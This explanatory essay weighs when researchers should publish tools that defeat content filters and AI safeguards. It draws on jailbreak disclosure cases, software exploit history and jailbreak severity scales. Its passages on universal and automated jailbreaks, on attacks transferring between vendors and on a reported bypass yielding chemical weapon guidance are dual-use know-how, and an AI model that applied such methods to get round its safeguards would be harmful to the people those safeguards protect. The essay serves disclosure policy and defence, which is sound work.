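# Publishing attack tools that can defeat content filters

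## What an attack tool against a content filter is, and what there is to decide

A content filter is any automated check that blocks or flags content. Social platforms run filters on the posts and images that people upload, and AI companies run them on the requests a model receives and the answers it produces. Researchers attack these filters to find weaknesses before someone hostile does, which is called red teaming. A successful attack can be reused as an attack tool to defeat the filter. The tool may be a written method, a set of inputs, code, or a model trained to attack. Attack tools are dual-use, because a company can use one to test and repair its filter, while other people can use the same tool to get past it.

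Suppose a team has written code that draws dangerous answers out of several companies' AI models, and no fix exists. If the team publishes the code, the affected companies and the smaller firms that build products on their models can test their systems the same day, but anyone who wants the dangerous answers can use it too. If the team keeps quiet, the weakness stays open to whoever finds it next. Telling the companies first is often the way out, but it doesn't always get results. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, recount that Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in October 2025. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal one works across a wide range of harmful requests. His report contained redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building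 a chemical weapon, but he received only an automatic reply.

Other people who found attacks have received more of a response. In spring 2025, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of software flaws to the companies concerned, handled a jailbreak that worked on eight companies' services with almost the same wording. Its public notice is *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), a paper written with British government support, presents attacks that beat safeguards in live use at two AI companies. Both companies reproduced the attack and were still working on mitigations when the paper came out.

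### What the filters are meant to stop

The simplest kind of filter compares each upload with a list of images already identified as illegal, mainly images of child sexual abuse. The service stores a compact fingerprint of each listed image and blocks any upload whose fingerprint is close enough to one of these. This stops known images from circulating again but doesn't catch new ones.

Platforms use moderation classifiers to catch content that no list can cover. A platform trains a model on labelled examples of, say, hate speech or nudity, and the model then scores each new post. The platform removes posts that score above one threshold and may send those above a lower threshold to a human moderator. Lowering the thresholds catches more harmful posts but also removes more innocent ones.

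Detectors of AI-made media estimate whether a person or a machine produced a text, picture or voice, and are used mainly against impersonation and fake news. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, were doubtful about how much protection such detectors give. A detector of faked voices on the telephone, for instance, might require surveillance of calls and would sometimes flag ordinary conversations. They also cite the team behind Grover, a model built to write fake news for research. Grover's detector did worse against articles that had already got past it once, unless the team trained it on many of those articles.

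AI models have filters of their own. Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, quotes a source that divides them into changes to the model itself, such as refusal training, and external tools, such as auxiliary classifiers. In refusal training, the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. Input and output classifiers are smaller AI systems that check the request or the answer and stop the exchange if it looks harmful. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company combines both in Claude Fable 5 and later analyzes usage for patterns of misuse.

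These classifiers cannot always tell from the content alone whether to block it. In a companion post, Anthropic forbids ransomware and other malware and permits ordinary debugging. Other work falls between the two, such as writing exploits and breaking into a network to test it, and criminals and hired security testers do it in much the same way. The difference is who is doing the work and with whose permission. A classifier usually cannot check either, so Anthropic blocks most of this work for now.

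The kinds of filter also differ in where they have to be repaired. A company that hosts its own model can put a new classifier in front of it for every user at once. Refusal training changes the model's parameters, so a repair has to reach every copy of the model.

### How much work each form saves

Researchers can publish an attack in several forms, and each more detailed form leaves an attacker with less to do. The least detailed form states only that a named filter can be defeated. Even this helps an attacker somewhat, because it shows that looking for a way past that filter is worthwhile.

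A general description also identifies the kind of weakness involved. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how language models' safeguards hold up over long conversations, gives this level of detail. It names broad categories of successful prompt, which earlier papers had already described, but withholds the exact wording. Researchers can measure how much work a description leaves for someone trying to build the attack, but they seldom do. When experienced research engineers tried to build the attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* from the public paper, its developers observed them and concluded that a working attack would still take substantial further research and development.

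Attackers can copy example inputs directly, but these may stop working once a vendor trains its filter on them. Code stays useful longer because it can produce new inputs. A packaged tool removes most of the remaining need for skill. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that different people gain at each step. A new insight matters most to capable attackers who could not quite have reached it themselves, code to less skilled attackers, and a trained model to those who could not afford the training.

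The difference between one step and the next can vary. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) turns published descriptions of jailbreaks into running code, so a description that seemed safely incomplete may not stay that way. The order of the steps can even reverse. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defends releasing working attack inputs on the ground that the code behind most jailbreaks is already public, so the inputs give attackers nothing new. This argument is reasonable for old methods but weak for a new method whose code nobody else has.

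Two terms help distinguish these cases. Capability gain is what an attacker can do with the tool that they couldn't do with what is already freely available. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique. A two-page description of an unknown jailbreak may provide a larger capability gain than a packaged tool for a well-known one.

### Form, audience and date

Researchers therefore have to decide more than whether to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the effect of a disclosure depends on what knowledge the researchers share, with whom, and when. In full disclosure, they give every detail to everyone at once. In coordinated disclosure, they first tell those who can fix the flaw, and tell the public after an embargo, which lasts until there is a fix or an agreed time has passed. In a restricted release, they share only with people whom they have checked or who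 accept conditions. In a staged release, they publish in steps, each depending on what the last one showed.

Actual releases mix these freely.

| Release | What the public got | Who got more, or got it earlier |
|---|---|---|
| *ADVERSA* | Results and broad categories of prompt | Researchers can ask the author for the full material; no vendor had notice |
| CERT/CC notice | A general description and the names of the affected services | The vendors in its contact record, 17 to 50 days ahead |
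| *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* | A paper that engineers could not easily turn into an attack | The companies whose systems the team had tested, at least six weeks ahead |
| *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* | Working attack inputs | Leading AI companies, before release |
| Grover, as Shevlane and Dafoe describe it | Code at once, the larger model several months later | Researchers who asked for the larger model by email |

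*ADVERSA* reports that vendors were deliberately not notified because the work had found no new technical vulnerability, only more instances of a known weakness. Whether that is a good reason depends on what a vendor could have done with the particular prompts, not on whether the category was new.

### Where the comparison with software bugs breaks down

Much of the argument about these choices borrows from software security, where a researcher who finds a bug usually tells the maker, waits, and then publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that this works for software because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the bug entirely, and automatic updates carry it to users. *Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between software disclosure and AI security, calls adapting existing processes "doomed to fail". That seems too strong, given that CERT/CC put a jailbreak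 through its ordinary process. British government agencies welcomed disclosure programmes for AI safeguards but left open how public they should be, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Software and AI do differ, but the differences do not all support the same conclusion about disclosure.

Retraining a filter seldom fixes a weakness permanently. After a reported bypass of Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases, but the company thinks it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust against jailbreaks. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, add that some flaws affect the whole model or would be prohibitively expensive to fix by retraining. A complete fix normally makes a published attack worthless,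 but here it comes late or not at all. That is a reason not to publish a working tool early, and equally a reason not to embargo it until the fix is complete.

How much weight this deserves is disputed. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term effort across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, and point to methods that let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If they are right, a few weeks of private notice could provide a good deal of protection.

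Attacks also transfer, meaning that an attack built on one system tends to work on others. A software bug can also affect several products if they share a component, but the eight services in the CERT/CC notice came from separate companies. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) concludes that several parties may have to act on a single finding. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve reporting systems and found that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder currently has to contact every party. Transfer is a reason against early publication, because one company's repair leaves the others exposed. It is also some reason to publish a warning fairly soon, with or without the code, because no finder can list every product that an attack might affect.

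A tighter filter blocks more legitimate use, whereas a software patch usually causes honest users little trouble. Anthropic's new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding, and the company had already acknowledged earlier that month that many users found the safeguards too broad. This makes a fairly good case for giving the vendor time, because a filter tightened in a hurry will tend to be too tight. But a vendor may decide to leave the weakness unfixed rather than annoy its customers, and then a long silence mainly hides that decision from the people it affects.

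An embargo helps much less with open-weight models. Anyone can download their parameters, and the maker cannot recall or update the copies, so the old copies keep the old weakness even if the maker trains a better version. That is a reason to give the people who run these copies an early warning, since they can often switch to another model or put a separate filter in front of the current one. It is also a reason to delay releasing working code, perhaps indefinitely, since the code will keep working on those copies. Lent and colleagues treat disclosure for such models as an open question and recommend making a best effort to alert the provider or the hosting platform.

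One difference favours publishing the attack itself. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observed in its earlier report *Securing AI* that customers often adapt a machine-learning system to their own needs, so a flaw in one version may be absent from another. A customer may have to run the attack to find out whether their version has the flaw, so CSET urged researchers to include working demonstrations. It also judged that such demonstrations were brittle and more useful as warnings than as weapons. This second judgement no longer holds up well for AI models, as the attacks on live safeguards in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* show, and the recommendation is much less safe to follow without it.

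### Who decides

Authors make most of these choices, often with little outside guidance. Lent and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, dated 2019 to 2024. None reported coordinated disclosure, and 41 didn't discuss ethics. The lack of reported disclosure is partly harmless, since many of the papers attacked old models or models that the authors had trained themselves, where there was little to report and sometimes nobody to tell. Authors may also have warned a vendor without writing it down. But the papers that attacked newer commercial models didn't report coordinated disclosure either.

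Funders could step in earliest, before an attack exists, by requiring an ethical assessment with the grant application. University ethics committees can review a study's plan, although Lent and colleagues report that strict ethics review is not yet the norm in language-technology research. Conference chairs and reviewers usually see the work once the tool is finished, when the remaining questions are what the paper should contain and whether to publish it. A reviewer who works for the company whose product the attack defeats must either alert the employer, which violates the authors' right to confidential review, or leave users exposed. The reviewer does not face this choice if the authors have already told the company.

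Sites that host code and models can take a tool down, but they can't remove the copies people have already made. Vendors decide whether to repair the filter and help decide what counts as a flaw. DeepSeek told CERT/CC that the report described a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability, but promised further work on its safeguards. Some vendors also control when findings can be published. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons forbid participants to publish without consent. Governments can also intervene. In June 2026, the United States imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning of a reported bypass.

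Shevlane and Dafoe advise authors to give no weight to the argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing anyway, since every group in a field can say this of every other. They suggest that authors instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. Authors who follow this advice would still consider what tools attackers already have and what they could find or build for themselves.

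## What the record of published attack code in software security shows

Security researchers have published working attacks on software for decades, usually as exploits, which are pieces of code that use a particular flaw to attack a system. These attacks leave countable traces, such as patch dates, intrusion alerts and copied code inside malware. Economists and security companies have used these traces to study whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. None of them ran an experiment, because nobody randomly chooses which flaws to publish early, and the flaws that researchers publish quickly may differ from those they hold back. The results are therefore less certain than the numbers make them look, but nobody has comparable data on content filters.

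### Pressure on vendors and on customers

Publication seems to make vendors repair their products sooner. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, to model how long vendors took to release patches. They estimated that disclosure raised the chance that a vendor with an unpatched flaw would release a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Vendors also moved faster on severe flaws, and more slowly on flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed. The data come from the early 2000s, when fewer vendors had a routine for handling reports, so the effect may be smaller now. Disclosing a flaw also doesn't require publishing working code, so a researcher may be able to put pressure on a vendor with an announcement alone.

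Customers still have to install the patch, and early publication seems to put less pressure on them. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* (2020) announced a study of 473 flaws that attackers were known to have used, out of more than 17,000 given a public identifier in 2019. Companies did not fix flaws more urgently when exploit code came out before the patch. But the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6*, which presents the analysis, reports that exploitation came 47 days earlier in these cases and that attackers were ahead for nearly the whole period. A follow-up, Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction v7*, found that defenders were ahead most of the time when the patch came first.

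The 47 days probably overstate the effect of researchers' publications. Duo, a security company, explains that the study counted attackers' own code as exploit code, along with researchers' demonstrations and tests for defenders. If criminals find a flaw first, exploit code exists before the patch and attacks begin early, even though no researcher has published anything. "Ahead" also has a narrow meaning, because the exploitation curve runs from the first organisation that detected an attack to the last. Its halfway point is half of those organisations, not half of all companies. Kenna, which sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first, commissioned the study and supplied the data, though Cyentia did the analysis independently. The direction of the result is still plausible, because customers cannot install a patch that doesn't exist.

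### What attackers do with early news

Ransbotham and Mitra (2013), in *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, tested full disclosure more directly. They used alerts from 2006 and 2007, generated by systems that watch for network attacks at 960 clients of an American security company. Of the 1,201 flaws they studied, 532 had appeared on a public forum, and the other 669 had gone only through coordinated disclosure with CERT/CC or a similar body. They controlled for the type of flaw, how complex it was to exploit, and whether a patch was available.

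To describe how attacks spread, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

N(t) = P / (1 + e^−(Rt − D))

Here N(t) is the number of firms that attackers have targeted by day t, P is the number they eventually target, R is the speed of the spread, and D sets how late the spread takes off. With full disclosure, attacks spread about 12 days sooner and reached slightly more firms. A firm's daily risk of a first attack through a given flaw also rose. Ransbotham and Mitra report a 49.7% increase, but 0.497 is the raw coefficient in their model, which corresponds to an increase of about 64%. The volume of attacks, however, was about 3.6% lower.

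They explain this as a race in which everyone learns of the flaw at once, so security companies hurry to put up partial protections and attackers have less time before their attacks stop working. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) again found that attacks on fully disclosed flaws started earlier and spread more widely, with no difference in total volume. The effect was larger when many other flaws were coming out, perhaps because attackers chose times when defenders were busy. In a post for LSE Business Review, they add that attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. They take this as a sign that defenders had put up protections faster, and they decline to conclude that limited disclosure is better. The inference about defenders is reasonable, but they did not observe the protections directly.

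An equal number of attacks doesn't mean equal harm. The alerts record attempted attacks, and an attempt in the first week, when few firms have any protection, is more likely to succeed than one in the third month. Every firm in the data was also paying a company for security services. Ransbotham and Mitra think it possible, and perhaps likely, that firms without such a service fare worse under full disclosure, because attackers turn to them instead. They also counted a flaw as immediately disclosed if it ever appeared on a public forum, even if somebody had told the vendor first, which probably makes the difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

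Attacks spread faster and further when a signature, a pattern that lets defenders recognise the attack in network traffic, was public. Ransbotham and Mitra suspect that attackers used the signatures to build their tools. Part of the increase may reflect better detection, since a system with a signature to match will notice more attacks. But if they are right, publishing even material written for defenders can help attackers. They suggest telling trusted security companies at the same time as the vendor, but concede that such information is hard to contain.

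### How soon exploits and attacks appear

Most flaws never get a public exploit. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, followed 75,807 flaws over six years and found public exploit code for 3,164 of them. About 4.1% had an exploit within a year. Among the flaws with exploits, the median wait was two days and the mean was 91, so the code usually appeared almost at once but occasionally came very late. Whether anyone published code depended heavily on the kind of flaw and only slightly on its severity score. The counts come from two public repositories, so they miss code that people posted elsewhere or kept to themselves. They also don't show whether anyone used the code in an attack.

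Newer work looks at the attacks themselves, and its results differ surprisingly widely. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from the security company Rapid7. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives yearly averages from Google's threat researchers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) covers a count by VulnCheck, another security company. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) uses 1,656 flaws from the American cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws.

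| Count | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid7, in Pogorelec | Public disclosure | Exploitation begins | Three days on average, 71% within a week (43 flaws) |
| Google, in Help Net Security | Patch becomes available | Exploitation begins | 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024, an estimated −7 in 2025 |
| VulnCheck, in Infosecurity Magazine | Public identifier appears | First known exploitation | On or before that day for 28.96% of flaws in 2025, up from 23.6% in 2024 |
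| Heaton | Flaw becomes public | CISA confirms exploitation | Median of 272 days, over a year for 46.9% |

Much of the gap arises because the sources measure time from different starting points. CISA only began its catalogue in late 2021 and then added many old flaws, so attackers could appear slow to exploit a flaw they had used for years. Google's mean is negative because some attacks start long before any patch. In VulnCheck's count, attackers sometimes learned of a flaw from a public advisory that came out before the official identifier. The safest reading is that attackers act within days on a substantial minority of the flaws they use, and return to old ones for years because many systems stay unpatched. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days for patching flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

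None of these counts compares flaws that had public exploit code with similar flaws that did not, so they show how fast attackers have become but not how much of that speed comes from publication. They do suggest that a patch protects few people a day after it is announced, so holding exploit code back for some weeks after the patch could still matter a good deal.

### The dispute over free attack tools

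An exploit attacks one flaw. Security professionals also publish general tools for breaking into systems and moving around inside them, usually free and with the source code. These offensive security tools resemble a jailbreak generator more than an exploit does, because each tool works against many targets and remains useful after one product is fixed.

Security practitioners Andrew Thompson and Richard Bejtlich criticise the publication of free attack tools because, they say, it moves development costs from attackers to defenders. An attacker can download a tool instead of hiring programmers, testing the code and waiting for it to work. Defenders, many of whom never asked for the tool, then have to learn to detect it. Supporters reply that companies need these tools to test whether their alarms detect attacks, and that people entering the profession need something to learn on.

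For years both sides argued from experience, with little data, as Paul Litvak pointed out in *The OST map*. Litvak, then a researcher at the security company Intezer, set out to measure how much attackers used these tools. According to Information Security Buzz (2020), he covered 129 open-source tools, drawing on malware samples and published security reports. He took characteristic patterns from the tools' code and searched for them in Intezer's database of code from known malware (Intezer, *VB2020*). A match on code is better evidence than a match on names or text, which attackers can easily change.

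Reuse of published attack code was widespread, from low-level criminals to groups working for governments. *Advanced Pasta Threat* (Litvak, 2020) and its accompanying talk found the most reuse among libraries that help malicious code hide inside other programs and tools for controlling a computer remotely. Attackers seldom reused ordinary password stealers, apparently because criminal forums already offered better ones. They also seldom used tools that took deep understanding to operate, even when the benefit was obvious. In an earlier post, *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware* (2020), Litvak wrote that unsophisticated groups use public tools in place of research and development they cannot do themselves, while advanced groups build the tools into their own software.

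This supports the critics' claim that attackers save work. It doesn't show how much harm the savings caused, because nobody knows what the same groups would have written or bought without the published code. The password stealers suggest that for some purposes the groups would have managed well without it. The method also misses attackers who rewrote the code thoroughly, and it doesn't measure how much defenders gained from the same tools.

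Supporters also reply that attackers who share public code share its weaknesses, and Litvak's own work provides some evidence for this. He wrote detection rules for the reused code, which is harder to disguise than text. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* reports that Intezer found many almost undetected samples from the Lazarus group, which works for North Korea, by looking for one public library. If every group wrote its own code, defenders would have to discover each version separately. Defenders can also make a tool less useful to attackers over time. Cobalt Strike, a commercial testing tool that criminals pirated, appeared in more than a quarter of the Google-owned firm Mandiant's investigations in 2021 and in 2% in 2025, as Help Net Security reports, though police action against pirated copies may also have contributed to the decline.

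The critics' best answer is that testing doesn't require giving the tool to everyone. A company can hire testers who hold the tool privately, or the developer can share it with defenders and publish only the detection rules. The organisations that run tests and write their own rules are also mostly large and well staffed, while a small hospital or town council first encounters the tool when a criminal uses it. Supporters can fairly object that limiting the tool to approved testers would exclude students and independent researchers. On balance, the critics seem to have the stronger argument about polished, ready-to-use tools, and the supporters about techniques that attackers already use but most defenders haven't seen.

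### Firesheep, Mimikatz and Mirai

In October 2010, Eric Butler released Firesheep, a browser extension that let anyone on an open wireless network take over nearby users' accounts on sites such as Facebook and Twitter. Specialists and the companies had known about the weakness for years, and the companies could have fixed it by encrypting the whole visit instead of just the login page. Firesheep made the attack so easy that journalists could demonstrate it in a café. Facebook offered full encryption as an option in January 2011 and Twitter followed in March.

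Firesheep is probably the best example of a published attack tool doing good, but its effect is easy to overstate. Google had already made encryption the default in Gmail in January 2010, and Facebook didn't do the same for all its users until 2013. Most web browsing became encrypted only around 2017, after revelations of government surveillance and the arrival of free certificates for website owners. Meanwhile, people on open networks bore the risk. The tool appears to have hastened a repair that a few very large companies could make centrally for all their users.

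Mimikatz, which Benjamin Delpy released in 2011, extracts Windows passwords from a computer that an attacker already controls, which can give the attacker access to many others. Delpy had warned Microsoft first, but the company did not consider the problem a real vulnerability because the attacker needed so much access to exploit it. Intruders were using the tool within months. Microsoft added safer defaults in Windows 8.1 in 2013 and stronger isolation of passwords in Windows 10 in 2015, but organisations replace Windows slowly, and some protections were optional. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which did billions of dollars of damage, used code derived from Mimikatz to spread inside companies. Professional testers use Mimikatz constantly, and it probably led Microsoft to act, but attackers were able to use it for years while the fixes spread.

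Criminals, not researchers, wrote Mirai. They used it to take over cameras, routers and other devices whose owners hadn't changed the factory passwords, and then to flood websites with traffic. They posted the source code on a hacker forum at the end of September 2016, probably to make themselves harder to identify. Other people quickly built their own versions, and three weeks later a network of devices infected with one of them attacked Dyn, a company that many large websites relied on, and made those sites unreachable for much of a day. Researchers learned something from reading the code, but most owners of the devices didn't know they had a problem, and many of the devices had no practical way of getting an update. Variants of Mirai are still in circulation.

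The cases differ mainly in how the repair could reach people. Facebook could protect its users without asking them to do anything, Microsoft needed its customers to upgrade, and with Mirai often nobody could act. The quality of the code and the good intentions of whoever released it seem to have mattered much less.

### Which conditions hold for content filters

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that software is an unusually favourable case for openness, and that AI researchers should not simply adopt its customs. Publication tends to help defenders when attackers would have found the flaw anyway, when defenders can use the knowledge, and when a fix exists and spreads. They doubt that much of AI research meets these conditions, especially where a system can be used against people and institutions, because a software update cannot change whom the public trusts. The software record fits their argument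 fairly well, since even there, exploit code published early often helped attackers until a fix was available.

Whether attackers would have found an attack without its publication depends on the attack. Attackers will probably find simple wording tricks without researchers' help, because large numbers of people try to talk AI models out of their refusals and share whatever works. Users of social platforms do much the same with banned words and images. But even engineers with the *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* paper could not easily rebuild an automated attack on the strongest safeguards. Litvak found that attackers pass over tools that are hard to use, which suggests that many would not try to rebuild such an attack, though they could easily use a packaged version.

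Defenders of content filters can also use published attack knowledge, but there are far fewer of them than in software security. After a software disclosure, thousands of organisations can switch off a feature or block suspicious traffic before the patch arrives, and the race that Ransbotham and Mitra describe depends on this. Only the company that runs a hosted model or a social platform can change its filter, and a private report reaches that company just as well as publication does. Firms that build products on someone else's model are a partial exception, because they can add their own filter. Releasing a tool publicly therefore mainly lets outsiders check whether a claimed repair works and puts pressure on the vendor. That pressure is valuable when a company ignores reports, as Barton-Cooper's experience with SpaceXAI shows can happen. However, the findings of Arora and colleagues leave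 open whether working code is needed to create it.

For hosted filters, the last condition has two parts, how well a fix spreads and how long it lasts. A fix spreads better than in ordinary software because there is no 87-day wait for customers to install it. The company also doesn't have to release a patch, which attackers of ordinary software can take apart to find the flaw. But the fix is seldom permanent, so a published tool that generates new variants can stay useful afterward.

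Open-weight models are closer to the Mirai case, because old copies can't be recalled and some of the people running them will never hear of the problem. Lists of known illegal images fall somewhere in between, because many separate services rely on the same fingerprinting methods and each would have to adopt a replacement. Detectors of AI-made media may be worse off than either, since a school or newsroom that uses a defeated detector gets no sign that its results have become unreliable. A prompt public warning is very useful in this case, and it can be given without publishing the tool.

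The software record most supports publishing a working tool in cases like Firesheep's, where attackers can already exploit the weakness easily and a company has an effective remedy that it chooses not to use. Some filters will fit that description, such as when a company omits a check that its competitors have run for a year. An unknown attack with no good remedy is closer to the flaws in Kenna's data whose exploit code came out before the patch.

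## Judging how much the tool would add for attackers

An attacker who gets past a filter doesn't always gain anything. The filter may have blocked a request only because it resembled a dangerous one, or the answer may be easy to find elsewhere. Before publishing a tool, a team therefore needs to estimate how much the tool would help an attacker. The team can identify the likely attacker, list what that attacker can already use, and measure what the tool adds.

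### Attacker, existing tools, difference

The first step is to decide which attacker to consider, because instructions for breaking into a company's network may be useless to a professional intruder but very valuable to a beginner. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks, so organised criminals are a realistic choice for a tool that unlocks help with hacking. For a tool that beats a platform's hate-speech classifier, the likely attacker is an ordinary user with a grudge and no technical skill. Considering two or three kinds of attacker is usually worthwhile, since the tool may add nothing for one and a lot for another.

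The list of what attackers can already use should include search engines, free hacking software, criminal forums, open-weight models, other companies' hosted models, and jailbreaks that already work on those models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested four leading models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, research by one of them combined simple public techniques and produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two of the four leading models it covered. An attacker can pick whichever model is easiest to break, so a new jailbreak of a well-guarded model adds little if a badly guarded one does the job equally well. It adds a lot if the well-guarded model is much more capable.

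To measure how much the tool adds, the team can try to reproduce its outputs with freely available models and software. An expert in the field then has to compare the two sets of results, because a long, detailed answer may still not work. Anthropic lowers its estimate of the gain when only some of a jailbreak's outputs work and it takes an expert to identify them, since the attacker still needs the judgement that the output was supposed to replace.

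*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) gives a more formal way to express the gain. It breaks cyberattacks into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm results. The estimates come from human experts, whom the team questioned in a Delphi study (a structured survey of a panel, usually in several rounds), and from language models playing the part of experts. A simulation then draws repeatedly from the range of estimates, so that the result carries their uncertainty. Without the steps and the simulation, the calculation is roughly:

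expected harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 groups each attempt five attacks a year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success costs the victim £100,000. The expected harm is £1 million a year. A new tool that brings in 20 more groups and raises the success rate to 15% would increase this to £3 million. But if free tools have already brought in 18 of those groups and raised everyone's success rate to 15%, the expected harm without the new tool is £2.85 million, and the new tool adds only £150,000 a year.

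Few teams will have good figures for any of these factors, but writing down rough ones is still useful because it forces the team to say where the gain would come from. A packaged tool mostly increases the number of attackers, while a jailbreak that unlocks expert answers mostly raises the chance that an attack succeeds or the harm it does.

### Why the baseline moves

How much a tool adds for attackers depends on what they can already use, which changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with two hypothetical jailbreaks involving Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, which became public in December 2021. In the first, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when, by assumption, no other model or tool can, and Anthropic rates the jailbreak as severe. In the second, a jailbreak leads a present-day model to the same flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so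 this jailbreak adds nothing and gets the lowest grade, although the model has done the same thing in both cases.

Each grade should therefore be dated. A team that graded its tool when it reported the weakness should grade it again before publishing, because freely available models may have caught up since. If they have, much of the reason for withholding the tool may be gone.

However, the baseline doesn't always move in the attacker's favour. If a company repairs a model that attackers had been using, a jailbreak of another model may become more valuable. A technique can also gain value as models improve. Unlike Log4Shell, a single discovery that only gets older, a jailbreak that still works on a vendor's next model gives attackers access to whatever that model can do. A universal jailbreak of a weak model might add almost nothing this year and a great deal next year. A low grade is therefore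 a better reason to publish particular outputs than a method that is likely to work on other models.

Publishing a tool also raises the baseline for later ones, so another tool of the same strength would add nothing. Ten teams could each publish a slight improvement on the last tool, correctly report a small gain, and together give attackers something that none of the teams would have released by itself. This is another reason to ask, as Shevlane and Dafoe advise, what the whole field should do. Each team also has to compare against a world in which its own tool is not public, because otherwise every tool would appear harmless once it was released.

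### Two scales for grading jailbreaks

Software security specialists rate the severity of flaws on a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). AI companies had nothing similar until Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) in July 2026. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's strongest models for defensive work. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* sees the proposal as a sign that the leading AI companies have reached a conclusion that specialists in software flaws reached years ago.

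In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test this version on different jailbreaks and has invited comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the scoring and adds that the Forum advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

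The two scales have nearly the same four axes. Anthropic's goes up to 4 for capability gain, while the Forum's runs from 0 to 3 on every axis.

| Axis | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's Version 1.0, as Tom's Hardware describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero: nothing beyond existing tools. Top: expert-level output, or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | Zero: no improvement on existing models or tools. Top: attack capabilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
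| Breadth, or scope | Zero: works on a single vulnerability. Higher: works on more targets, tasks or types of attack | Zero: works for one action or target and cannot be adapted. Top: works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of weaponization, or deployment | Low: skilled prompting and many retries. High: works on the first or second try | Zero: a highly knowledgeable person must steer it. Top: a novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
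| Discoverability, or ease of discovery | Zero: takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Top: public, or nearly as easy to find as if it were | Zero: takes great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure. Top: anyone can look it up and use it |

The Forum uses a broader baseline for capability gain than Anthropic does, because it counts what attackers can buy on the black market. In an example from Tom's Hardware, a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic adds little, since criminals already sell such attacks. It scores higher only if the model makes the attack better than what is for sale. Anthropic mentions scanners, public exploit frameworks and comparable public resources as its baseline, and elsewhere weaker AI models. The Forum's baseline seems right for organised criminals, but it may understate the gain for a beginner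 who has no money or doesn't know where to buy.

Anthropic and the Forum also define their top scores for gain differently. Anthropic's depends on what the output does for an expert, while the Forum's depends on how close the jailbroken model comes to the same model with no safeguards. A jailbreak could make a mediocre model perform as if it had no safeguards and still offer nothing that attackers lack, which would fit the Forum's descriptions of both zero and three. Zero is presumably the right score, since the Forum treats a jailbreak with no gain over other means as outside the purpose of the scale.

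A jailbreak gets the Forum's top score for scope if it works for just two unrelated kinds of attack. That is a fairly low bar, and a universal jailbreak that works for nearly everything gets the same score.

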